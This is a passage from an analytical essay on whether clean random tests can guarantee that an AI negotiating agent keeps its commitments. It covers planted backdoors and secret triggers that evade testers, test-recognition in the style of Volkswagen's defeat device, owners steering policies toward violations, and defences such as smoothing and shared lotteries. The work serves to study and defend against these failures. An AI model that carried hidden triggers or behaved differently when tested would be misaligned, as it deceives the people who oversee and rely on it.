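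Buyers often lack even the figures for repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gave attack success rates for up to 100 attempts on one benchmark and up to 200 on others. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks, which doesn't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Google published no prompt-injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

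None of these percentages transfers directly to the agent that should refuse any share below 40 units. The He and Zharmagambetov competition covered tool calling, coding and computer use, which are quite different from haggling over a price. A customer who wants a bargain may try less hard than a competitor in a hacking contest, or harder if the bargain is large enough. The customer may also not need hidden instructions, since the agent is supposed to read and respond to the offer.

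## When the policy's maker plants the failing situation

The contractors who attacked the story filter and the researchers who beat KataGo had to search for failures because they hadn't trained the policies themselves. Whoever trains a policy can put a failure into it and skip the search. Researchers call a planted failure a *backdoor* and a situation that sets it off a *trigger*.

Suppose a firm hires a contractor to train the agent that should refuse any share below 40 units. The contractor makes it accept any offer containing a secret sequence of ten word-pieces, then sells the sequence to the firm's trading partners. An owner can also cheat with an agent it trained itself. If the agent has promised a partner at least 40 of every 100 units, the owner gains whenever the agent gives the partner less, and the owner can plant an exception for a situation it knows how to bring about.

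A counterparty has almost no chance of finding such a sequence by searching, because the policy's response to a near miss doesn't show that it was close. This suits the maker, who already knows the sequence and wants nobody else to find it. With a vocabulary of 50,000, extending the sequence from ten word-pieces to eleven makes it 50,000 times rarer and takes the maker almost no extra effort, so a tester can't compensate by drawing more random cases.

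### A car that recognised its test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that recognised official emissions tests. Regulators ran these tests on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. The software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to detect a test, and ran the emission controls fully only during one. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

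The cars would have kept passing the laboratory test however often it was repeated, but they broke the emissions rules in ordinary driving. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered this when they drove two of the models on public roads with portable instruments and measured emissions far above the limit. In effect, they replaced the laboratory's $D$ with one drawn from real use. Testing in real use would not expose a rare trigger, because the policy keeps its commitment there too until someone presents the trigger.

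### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies whether the buyer of a trained model can rule out a backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the network on applications the company has never seen, and it does well. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

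Their definition compares an honestly trained model $h$ with a backdoored model $\tilde h$. A tester $A$ receives one of them and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester,

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of $n$. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. If an efficient tester flags 90% of backdoored models, it must also flag almost exactly 90% of clean ones, so its result is no evidence of whether a model is backdoored.

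### Hidden from queries, and hidden in the weights

A maker can add a backdoor to any model that gives a yes-or-no answer or a single score, including an agent that accepts or refuses offers. If testers can only run the model, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ, even by choosing each query based on earlier answers. This result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

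A tester who also has the altered model's weights may notice that something is wrong with it, but under the cryptographic assumption, no efficient tester can find a trigger. Even someone who has watched the maker use the backdoor many times can't produce a new one. GPT-6 Astra similarly identified poisoned language models from their weights without finding their triggers, though it may have failed only because it lacked the skill.

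For two kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues prove the stronger result that a tester with all the weights and the training data can't tell whether there is a backdoor. The first kind uses random Fourier features, a method that draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. The second kind has a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The proof for this kind assumes that nobody can efficiently detect a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of random data.

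In both cases, the maker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and interferes only with the random numbers it uses. A buyer could therefore check every step of the training and still miss the backdoor, unless they also knew where the random numbers came from.

These results also affect audits for robustness. Suppose a training method produces networks that never fail under small changes to the input. If a maker can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a network, no efficient tester can tell a robust network from one in which every input is a small change away from failure.

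### What the theorems leave out

The word "efficient" excludes a tester with unlimited time, who could try every input. The hardness assumptions are unproven, though much of modern cryptography depends on them. The definition describes what happens as $n$ grows and gives no number of tests for a network of a given size. The theorems concern what a maker can do on purpose and don't imply that ordinary training produces such triggers.

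The result for disclosed weights covers only two shallow designs in which the first layer stays random, whereas developers of language models train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Researchers have since studied deeper networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, examines backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who has the weights.

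A buyer may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. One method adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's outputs, so that small changes to the input have little effect. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this works if the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. A maker who knows the noise level can choose a trigger that makes a larger change. The method also requires a clear definition of a small change to the input, which is lacking for offers written in words.

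A supplier of training data has less power than the maker if it can plant a backdoor only through the labels on the examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such a supplier can't achieve cryptographic secrecy. If training can learn the rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can rerun the training and recover the rule. The supplier can't use labels to plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn.

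Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. This helps a defender who has already collected examples of triggers, perhaps from an investigation after an incident, but not one who has only a clean test record. The proof also doesn't apply to a maker who sets the weights or chooses the random numbers.

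### A secret that testers can't reconstruct

Srivastava's bounds for random and adaptive testers show that a large gap between testing and use requires inside information. Srivastava also proves a theorem about a party that has such information. The theorem relies on a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. The policy checks each input for a trigger, and the holder of the secret can produce triggers at will. The tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

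A random test input is then a trigger with probability $2^{-n}$, while the holder of the secret can make every input in use a trigger. For $n = 128$, the chance that 30,000 random tests include a trigger is about $10^{-34}$. No efficient tester can tell the safe policy from the unsafe one noticeably better than by guessing, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers.

The theorem fails if the tester can run the policy's trigger check separately, because the tester could then use it to construct a trigger. The theorem therefore applies when outsiders can test the policy only through the owner's service, but not when its weights are public. The query result of Goldwasser and colleagues is stronger in this respect, because publishing the weights doesn't let the tester find a trigger.

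Keeping the weights private makes it harder for a counterparty to find accidental failures, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest maker to hide a planted one. An honest owner who keeps the weights private therefore gives up a way of showing that the policy has no planted failure.

### Flagging the trigger when it appears

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a study of testing for the US Air Force, calls testing against all possible triggers intractable. It recommends making backdoors harder to plant and monitoring systems for poor performance while they run. Testers would simulate a backdoor attack to check that the monitor detects it. A monitor designed to detect a general decline could still miss one bad deal, so a defender also needs a way to judge individual inputs.

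Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this task into a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution $D$ and an original function $f$ from a given class. The function answers yes or no to each input.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ by drawing it from $D$.
3. The attacker picks a second function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ at $x^*$, but on random inputs from $D$ it may differ with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
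4. The defender receives either $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must tell which. The defender can read the function and draw more examples from $D$.

Guessing wins half the time. A class of functions is defendable if some method wins with probability close to 1.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The best achievable chance of winning is

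$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defence works when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. A rarer trigger is harder to find in a random test, but in this game it is easier to flag.

This is because the defender can learn a new function from the suspect one. Suppose the backdoored bargaining policy differs from the original on at most one offer in a million. The defender draws 200,000 ordinary offers, records the policy's answers and uses them to predict its answer to the offer that has just arrived. The sample has an 82% chance of containing no offer on which the two policies differ, in which case the prediction reflects only the original's behaviour. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote is "refuse" and the policy accepts, the defender flags the offer. The method works only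 if the class is simple enough to learn from that many examples, which is why $d$ matters.

### Which classes a defender can protect

The general method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also show that if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, an efficient defender can protect the class by the same voting method.

Some classes, such as decision trees, allow a much faster defence. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about individual bits of the input. Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible endpoints, inputs are uniformly random, and the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in a trillion. Each question at most halves the share of inputs that follow the same path, so for the change to be this rare, the trigger must go through at least 20 questions in either the original tree or the altered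 one. The trigger is a random input, and fewer than one random input in 1,000 goes through that many questions in the original tree. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the altered tree, and the defender can detect the trigger just by counting the questions.

Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can represent any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length, are not efficiently defendable. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be efficiently scrambled so that nobody can tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. The attacker can then change the answer at a single input, and no efficient defender can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing, even when given that input and the whole program. Neural networks can compute any such circuit, so neural networks in general aren't efficiently defendable either. The result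 doesn't rule out defences for narrower classes of network.

### Why chance has to pick the trigger

All the positive results depend on the random draw in the game's second step. The two bargaining policies described earlier differ only in their answer to one customs declaration. If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could call either policy the original and the other the backdoored version. The defender would see a policy and a customs declaration, but couldn't tell whether the policy's answer had been altered.

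The attacker must also choose the original function before $x^*$ is drawn. Otherwise, it could pick an original that already has an exception at $x^*$ and produce the "backdoored" version by moving the exception elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues show that the defender could then do no better than guess, even for functions that return 1 on one input and 0 on all others, a class with a VC dimension of only 1.

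These guarantees don't cover an exception that the maker plants for customs declarations, because the maker has chosen the trigger. They apply when the maker has to make the agent fail on an offer that someone else drew from the ordinary flow. Christiano and colleagues see a similar gap in the application that motivated their work, an AI system that learns to cooperate only when it seems to be in training, and whose triggers nobody draws at random. They think defences that examine how a model reaches its answer may carry over better than defences that relearn its behaviour, but they have few examples of the first kind.

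A stated commitment partly makes up for the missing random draw. The defender doesn't have to work out how an unaltered policy would respond to an offer of 1 unit, because the commitment requires it to refuse. A bank or other firm that runs a contractor's policy on its own computers can check each action against the rule before carrying it out. If the maker also runs the policy, as an owner making a promise usually does, the other side may learn of a violation only afterward.

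## What a findable violation does to threats and promises

The agent refuses offers below 40 of the 100 units so that its owner gets at least 40. When the policy accepts 1 unit, the owner loses 39. The average loss depends on who decides when this happens.

Suppose that chance supplies the wording of each offer, and that the policy will accept 1 unit in one wording out of 10,000. The proposer runs a copy of the policy on whatever wording comes up, offers 1 unit if that will work, and otherwise offers 40. The owner's average loss per meeting is

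$$39 \times p = 39 \times \tfrac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.0039 \text{ units}.$$

A proposer who can pick the wording costs the owner 39 units in every meeting, 10,000 times as much.

A proposer who doesn't know which wordings work would be foolish to make a low offer. Offering 1 unit in a random wording earns 99 units with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.0099, while offering 40 earns a certain 60. The low offer earns more on average only if $p$ is above 60/99, or about 61%, so a policy could break its commitment half the time and still get offers of 40 from uninformed proposers.

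The owner gets 1 unit from a proposer who has found the customs declaration. An agent with no commitment would get the same from a proposer who knows that the agent prefers 1 unit to nothing.

### Who gains from a violation

A refusal works like a threat. Carrying it out hurts both sides, and the other side gains if the policy fails to carry it out. So the counterparty has a reason to search for the failing situation, and the owner has a reason to find it first and remove it. (If the owner is an extortionist, the victim is the one who benefits from a findable failure.)

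With a promise, the owner gains from a violation, like Schelling's borrower who would rather keep the money. The owner therefore has a reason to search for one, and the partner needs protection. The owner is also much better placed to search and may have planted the failure itself.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual model of a promise that each side is tempted to break. Two firms agree to swap goods, and each can ship or cheat. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses payoffs it calls traditional. Each firm gets 3 if both ship and 1 if neither does. If only one ships, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each firm earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, so without some commitment neither ships.

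Now one firm lets a policy decide for it, and promises that the policy will ship whenever the partner does. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy breaks this promise in the deal at hand. A partner who relies on the promise gets $3(1-q)$ on average, and one who walks away gets 1. Relying is at least as good when

$$3(1-q) \ge 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q \le \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If chance picks the situation, $q$ is just the violation rate $p$, and few random tests are needed. Three tests without a violation put the 95% upper limit on $p$ at 63%. Many promises leave less room for error. A lender who lends 100 units to get 105 back can tolerate a default probability of at most 5/105, or 4.8%, but 62 clean tests are enough to show with 95% confidence that the probability is below that limit.

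If the owner can steer to a violation, $q$ is 1 and the condition fails, no matter how many tests were clean. A partner who expects this refuses the deal, and both sides get 1 instead of 3. An honest owner also loses those 2 units unless the partner can tell it from a dishonest one. With these payoffs, relying on a stranger's promise is still worthwhile if at most two thirds of owners would cheat.

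If a refusal fails, the owner is no worse off than if it had never made a commitment, so a findable violation in a threat mostly changes who gets the money. A broken promise leaves the partner with 0, less than it would get by walking away, so a findable violation in a promise can stop the deal from happening.

### Programs that read each other

Disclosure can make a promise believable even in a single deal where both sides act at once. Critch and colleagues credit the idea to Moshe Tennenholtz, who published it in 2004. In his version of the game, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then acts. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

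Tennenholtz's example is a program, now known as CliqueBot, that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies of CliqueBot earn 3 each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. But renaming one variable in either copy would end the cooperation, and Critch and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found the idea too fragile for practical use.

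Their alternative, DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), looks for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DUPOC. Two copies of DUPOC also cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough. The proof establishes what the opponent will do in the game about to be played, so an opponent can't gain DUPOC's trust by cooperating in other games and then defect in this one.

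Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tried a less demanding way of reading code. They gave language models the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time. In a second experiment, language models wrote programs to play against each other, and each could read the opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Models instructed to deceive did not earn much more than their opponents. This suggests readable code makes cheating harder, although all the players were copies of one model.

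A neural policy has no such code to read. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, carry the idea over to players who choose numbers instead of programs. In their simplest version, player $i$ picks a number $\theta_i$ and cooperates with probability

$$\sigma(\theta_i + \gamma\,\theta_{-i}),$$

where $\theta_{-i}$ is the opponent's number, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly each player responds to the other's number. When $\gamma$ is large enough, raising my own number makes my opponent noticeably more cooperative, which can repay me for cooperating more myself. For players who start near the middle and improve their payoffs in small steps, the switch from less to more cooperation comes at

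$$\gamma^* = \frac{T+P-R-S}{R+T-P-S},$$

where $R$, $P$, $T$ and $S$ are the payoffs for mutual cooperation, mutual defection, cheating and being cheated. With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, this is 3/7.

So players can cooperate without reading each other's code. In this model, though, each player sees all of the opponent's parameters, and a short formula determines the opponent's behaviour from them. Publishing a bargaining agent's weights also reveals its parameters, but there is no equally simple way to predict from them what the agent will do. Todorov and colleagues leave partial and noisy transparency to later work.

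### Deviations that leave no trace

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study partial transparency in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Each program receives some information about its opponent's program, but different programs may produce the same information.

They define a player as having *undetectable deviations* if it can always change what its program does without changing what the opponent learns. More exactly, take any program $\pi$ that the player might submit, any information $\mu$ that the program might receive, and any action $x$. There must be another program $\rho$ that

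1. gives the opponent exactly the same information as $\pi$ does, and
2. takes action $x$ when it receives $\mu$.

They prove that if neither player randomizes and both have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. These are the pairs of actions in which neither player gains by changing only its own action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection, the same outcome as if neither player had disclosed anything.

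To prove this, suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but player 1 could do better against player 2's current action by switching to $x$. Player 1 can then submit the program $\rho$ that looks the same and plays $x$. Player 2's program receives the same information as before, so it acts as before, and player 1 earns more. This contradicts equilibrium, so player 1 must already be playing a best reply. The same argument applies to player 2. Conversely, any Nash equilibrium of the original game can be reproduced by a pair of programs that ignore their input and always play the equilibrium actions.

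In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one owner with undetectable deviations is enough to prevent cooperation. By the argument above, that owner must cheat in every equilibrium. Its partner can always secure at least 1 by not shipping, so the partner won't accept 0, and both end up with 1.

Duclaux and colleagues apply the definition to testing. If the opponent sees only what a program does on a set of test inputs, the player can deviate on every other input without detection. Testing can then deter cheating only if the program can't tell test inputs from those in the real interaction. Volkswagen's cars failed this condition because their software recognised the laboratory test schedule.

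Random tests are harder to evade than a published schedule because the owner doesn't know which situations the tester will draw. The owner can't be sure that a deviation will go unnoticed, so the theorem doesn't apply exactly, but cheating can still be worth the risk. Suppose the owner adds an exception for a situation that $D$ produces with probability $\varepsilon$, and can bring that situation about in the real deal. The owner gets 5 if the tests miss the exception and 1 if they find it, because the partner then walks away. Keeping the promise would have earned 3. Cheating therefore gives the owner a higher average payoff whenever the tests have less than an even chance of finding the exception. For 30,000 tests, that means any $\varepsilon$ below about 2.3 in 100,000. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the owner gets 4.88 on average.

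The theorem has weaker implications for refusals. In the bargaining game, offering 40 and refusing anything lower is already a Nash equilibrium, so reducing the game to its original form doesn't rule it out. The customs declaration undermines this equilibrium by giving the proposer a better option than offering 40.

Some information short of full disclosure can be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with a library of eight programs, in which each program got a partial signal about which of the eight it was facing. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed. When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident in the opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs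 that insisted on certainty needed full transparency. (The sharp jump depends on how one settles some outcomes that turn on an open question in logic, but high transparency sustains cooperation either way.)

These thresholds come from a world with eight possible opponents. A test that finds no violations in a neural network rules out many policies but still leaves a vast number that differ only in situations the test didn't sample. Duclaux and colleagues are also wary of the cooperation itself, because their main concern is collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another.

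### A commitment seen through noise

Economists have studied a milder problem, in which the other side observes the commitment itself but sometimes misreads it. Bagwell (1995) concluded in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in the observation destroys the advantage of committing first.

Take two firms that choose how much to produce. The leader moves first and would like to commit to a large output, so that the follower cuts back. These are the payoffs in Bagwell's example as Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets it out, with the leader's payoff first:

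| | Follower cuts back | Follower produces the usual amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a large amount | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader produces the usual amount | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader produces a large amount, the follower cuts back, and the leader gets 5. If the follower can't see it, the leader earns more by producing the usual amount whatever the follower does, and both firms get 4.

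Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain the leader will produce a large amount, it will dismiss a report to the contrary as an error and cut back anyway. But then the leader can produce the usual amount and get 6, so the follower was wrong to be certain. The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomizes gives each firm 4, even if the report is wrong only once in a million times.

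Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on excluding randomized choices. In the example with 1% noise, there is another equilibrium in which the leader produces the large amount 99% of the time. The follower cuts back whenever the report is "large", and 49% of the time when it is "usual". Because the leader sometimes produces the usual amount, the follower has a reason to take a report of "usual" seriously. The leader gets 4.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. Turocy's computation shows that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the report is right at least 75% of the time. At exactly 75%, the leader still gets 4.5.

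People seem to behave more as van Damme and Hurkens predict. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students play a similar game for money, with reports that were wrong 0%, 1% or 10% of the time. In the first round, only 7 of 20 leaders made the committing move with 10% noise, compared with 15 of 20 without noise. By the fifth round, 14 of 20 did with 10% noise and 19 of 20 with 1% noise. In a longer session with 10% noise, 9 of 11 leaders made that move in each of the last three rounds. Followers mostly trusted the reports, ignoring only 16 of the 212 that indicated the leader had committed.

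*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the reply to games with many leaders and followers. Except for special combinations of payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation can still be approximately reached when observation is slightly noisy. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* describes a class of markets where this result fails, because the payoff from committing depends on prices that others choose from a continuous range.

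The kind of noise also matters. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) finds that the leader regains its advantage if the follower's reading is always close enough to the true quantity. This condition limits the error in every reading, whereas a clean random test limits only how often the policy goes wrong.

*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) has the model closest to random testing, in which the follower sees a finite number of samples of the leader's randomized play. In some of its examples, the commitment that would be ideal under perfect observation loses its advantage. Such a commitment can leave the follower at the point of switching from one reply to another, so a small sampling error can lead it to choose the wrong one. The commitments in the running examples are much less sensitive to such errors. An uninformed proposer would change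 its offer at a violation rate of 61% and a partner would walk away at 67%, so it hardly matters whether the true rate is 1 or 3 in 10,000.

The cost of observation may be a bigger problem than the noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a small amount to observe the leader's action, the payoffs are the same as if it couldn't observe the action. A follower that feels sure what it would see has no reason to pay, so a leader that expects this has no reason to keep its commitment. Commitment regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational. Testing a policy also costs money, so a partner that trusts every policy to pass may stop testing.

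None of this protects a commitment from a violation that one side controls. The report in Bagwell's example is wrong at random, so the follower can still learn something from it. If the leader could make the report read "large" no matter how much the leader produced, the follower would learn nothing from it. The leader would then produce the usual amount, and both firms would get 4 whether or not they randomized. An owner that can pass a random test and then steer to a violation is in the same position as that leader.

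### When exploitation pays

Burglars can pick most locks, but people still rely on them because breaking in is usually more trouble than it is worth. A commitment with a rare failure could work for the same reason.

Suppose that a proposer can search for a failing situation on a private copy of the policy, at a cost of $c$ units. The search succeeds with probability $s$. If it succeeds, the proposer takes 99 units and pays a penalty $F$. Otherwise it makes the ordinary offer and keeps 60. Searching pays if

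$$s(99-F) + (1-s)\,60 - c > 60,$$

which simplifies to

$$s\,(39-F) > c.$$

With an even chance of success and no penalty, it is worth spending up to 19.5 units on the search. A penalty of 30 lowers this to 4.5, and a penalty of 39 or more removes the incentive to search. But it is hard to see who would impose such a penalty, since the proposer made an offer and the agent accepted it.

A proposer without a private copy can only experiment in the real negotiation, where a failed experiment loses the deal and the 60 units it would have brought. Without a penalty, the proposer needs at least a 61% chance of success before trying. With a private copy, even a 1% chance is worth taking if the search costs less than 0.39 units.

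The same condition applies to each trial run. If a run finds a failure with probability $r$, it is worth making as long as it costs less than $39r$ units, again assuming no penalty. For random draws, $r$ equals the violation rate $p$, so at a rate of 1 in 10,000 the limit is 0.0039 units. A guided search can have a much higher $r$. An improvement like the one for the simulated standing agents, from 1 in 110,000 to 1 in 33, would raise the limit from 0.00035 units to about 1.2.

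Suppose a unit is worth a dollar and a searcher's time costs $60 an hour. The gain of 39 units then pays for 39 minutes of work. Contractors attacking the retrained story filter took 26 minutes per failure with their tool and 44 minutes without it, so the attack would have been profitable only with the tool. Injuries in fan fiction are a different problem from low offers, so these times are only a rough guide. But when the stakes are higher, the gain can easily exceed the cost of the search. If a unit is worth $1,000, the same gain pays for 650 hours.

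A proposer can also reuse the same failure until the owner notices and retrains the policy. If the failure works in $m$ deals, the condition becomes $ms(39-F) > c$. A search that costs 500 units and succeeds half the time isn't worthwhile for a single deal, but it becomes worthwhile if the failure works in at least 26. Proposers who share what they find can split the cost.

The objection is strongest for an owner who deals with many strangers, few of whom will search. If a share $h$ of them exploit the failure, the owner gets $40 - 39h$ units on average. With one exploiter in 1,000, the average is 39.96, far more than the 1 unit the owner would get with no commitment. Even if half exploit it, the average is 20.5. But $h$ can rise, and a test on $D$ doesn't measure it.

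For a promise, the owner is the one who decides whether to search. Breaking the promise raises its payoff from 3 to 5, so exploitation pays if

$$s\,(2-F) > c.$$

An owner who planted the failure already knows where it is, so $s$ is 1 and $c$ is close to zero. Only the penalty can then deter the owner, who must lose at least 2 units on average. If the partner catches only half of all violations, the penalty must be at least 4 units. It could be a forfeited bond or the partner's refusal to deal again, which would lose the owner 2 units for every later deal it would have had. Refusing to deal again is no penalty in their last deal, because the owner has no later business to lose.

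## What can restore a guarantee

The upper limit from a clean random test holds in use only if the situations the policy faces come from the test distribution $D$. The most direct way to restore the guarantee is to make sure they do.

### Limiting the choice

The two sides can restore a guarantee by letting a lottery choose the offer. The owner publishes the policy and can no longer change it, and then the lottery draws a situation from $D$. If the policy has passed 30,000 random tests, the chance of a violation is at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. This bound holds even if the counterparty knows the whole failure set, because it can't make any of those situations occur.

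Neither side should control the lottery. The two sides can run it together by numbering the messages in a file, each sealing a number in an envelope, and then opening both envelopes. They add the two numbers and count down the file to that message, returning to the top if they pass the end. If either side chose its number at random, every message is equally likely to be picked, whatever number the other side chose. Neither side may cancel the draw and start again, because the counterparty could then redraw until it got a situation where the policy fails.

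A proposer who can't choose what to offer isn't really bargaining, so the lottery could instead choose only the wording and let the proposer choose the share. If $D$ contains the 40 possible shares from 0 to 39 equally often, with independent wording, the proposer's choice makes any situation at most 40 times as likely as it is under $D$. The tilt factor is then 40, which raises the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 40 in 10,000. The owner can bring it back to 1 in 10,000 with 1.2 million clean tests.

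A guarantee is also possible when the counterparty has some choice over the wording. Suppose it picks from a menu of 100 messages drawn independently from $D$. The probability that a given message appears on the menu is at most 100 times its probability under $D$, so the tilt factor is at most 100 however the counterparty chooses. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, describe a cap of this kind as a common assumption in learning theory. In a negotiation, somebody has to enforce the cap. The menu no longer guarantees it if the counterparty can also send the policy text through a file name, a comments box or a long earlier conversation.

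If both sides agree to bargain through a form, the owner may be able to test every situation. A form with 40 low shares, 50 products, 12 delivery months and 3 payment terms has 72,000 possible entries. If the policy also sees three earlier offers, each a whole number from 0 to 100, there are about 74 billion situations. A computer that runs the policy a million times a second can check them all in 21 hours. With five earlier offers, the same check would take 24 years.

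A complete check also finds failures that the policy's maker planted, as long as the list covers everything the policy receives as input, such as the time of day. However, people can then give the policy only the information that the form has fields for.

### Adding noise after the choice

Randomized smoothing leaves the choice of input to the counterparty and then blurs it. The owner adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier $g$ built from a network $f$ as

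$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x+\varepsilon)=c],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. Suppose that $f$ gives its most common answer on at least a fraction $p_A$ of the noisy copies, and any other answer on at most a fraction $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every input closer to $x$ than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

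If there are only two possible answers, this simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. When 99% of the noisy copies agree, $R$ is $2.33\sigma$.

The worst case in the proof is the network whose majority answer changes after the smallest move of the input. In that network, the 1% of copies that get a different answer fill a half-space whose boundary is $2.33\sigma$ from the input. Their share grows as the input moves towards the boundary and reaches one half only at the boundary. The half-space formula for distance was bad news earlier because a counterparty needed only one failure at that distance. Here the failures must also outvote the correct answers. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

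Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the owner estimates it by sampling. Random sampling is sound here because the owner draws the noise after the counterparty has chosen the input. If 30,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the rule of three gives a lower bound of 0.9999 on $p_A$, which corresponds to a radius of $3.7\sigma$. Using a hundred times as many copies increases the radius by only 28%, to about $4.75\sigma$.

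Smoothing also reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. With a noise level of 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images, and on 49% it was right and provably stayed right under any change shorter than 0.5. They report that a change of length 1 could alter ten pixels by 80 brightness levels out of 255, or a thousand pixels by 8. To guarantee answers against changes shorter than 3, they needed more noise, and the two figures fell to 44% and 12%.

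The theorem guarantees that the answer stays the same near $x$, but not that it is correct. If the smoothed policy refuses a plainly worded offer of 1 unit, it also refuses everything within distance $R$ of that offer. However, the customs declaration may be far from every plainly worded offer, and the underlying policy may accept most noisy copies of it. The smoothed policy would then accept the declaration too, and a counterparty who is free to choose the situation could choose this one.

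The noise doesn't have to be normally distributed. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a general form of the method that also covers inputs that aren't lists of continuous numbers. For example, the owner might hide a random 90% of the word-pieces in a bargaining message before the policy reads it. If two messages of equal length differ in six places, all six are hidden 53% of the time ($0.9^6 = 0.53$), and the messages then look identical to the policy. If the policy refuses almost every masked copy of one message, it must also refuse most masked copies of the other.

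An agent that sees only a tenth of each message will negotiate poorly. Also, the shares "39" and "41" differ by one token, yet the agent should refuse the first and may accept the second. The owner would have to put the share in a separate, unmasked field.

### Correcting a program that is usually right

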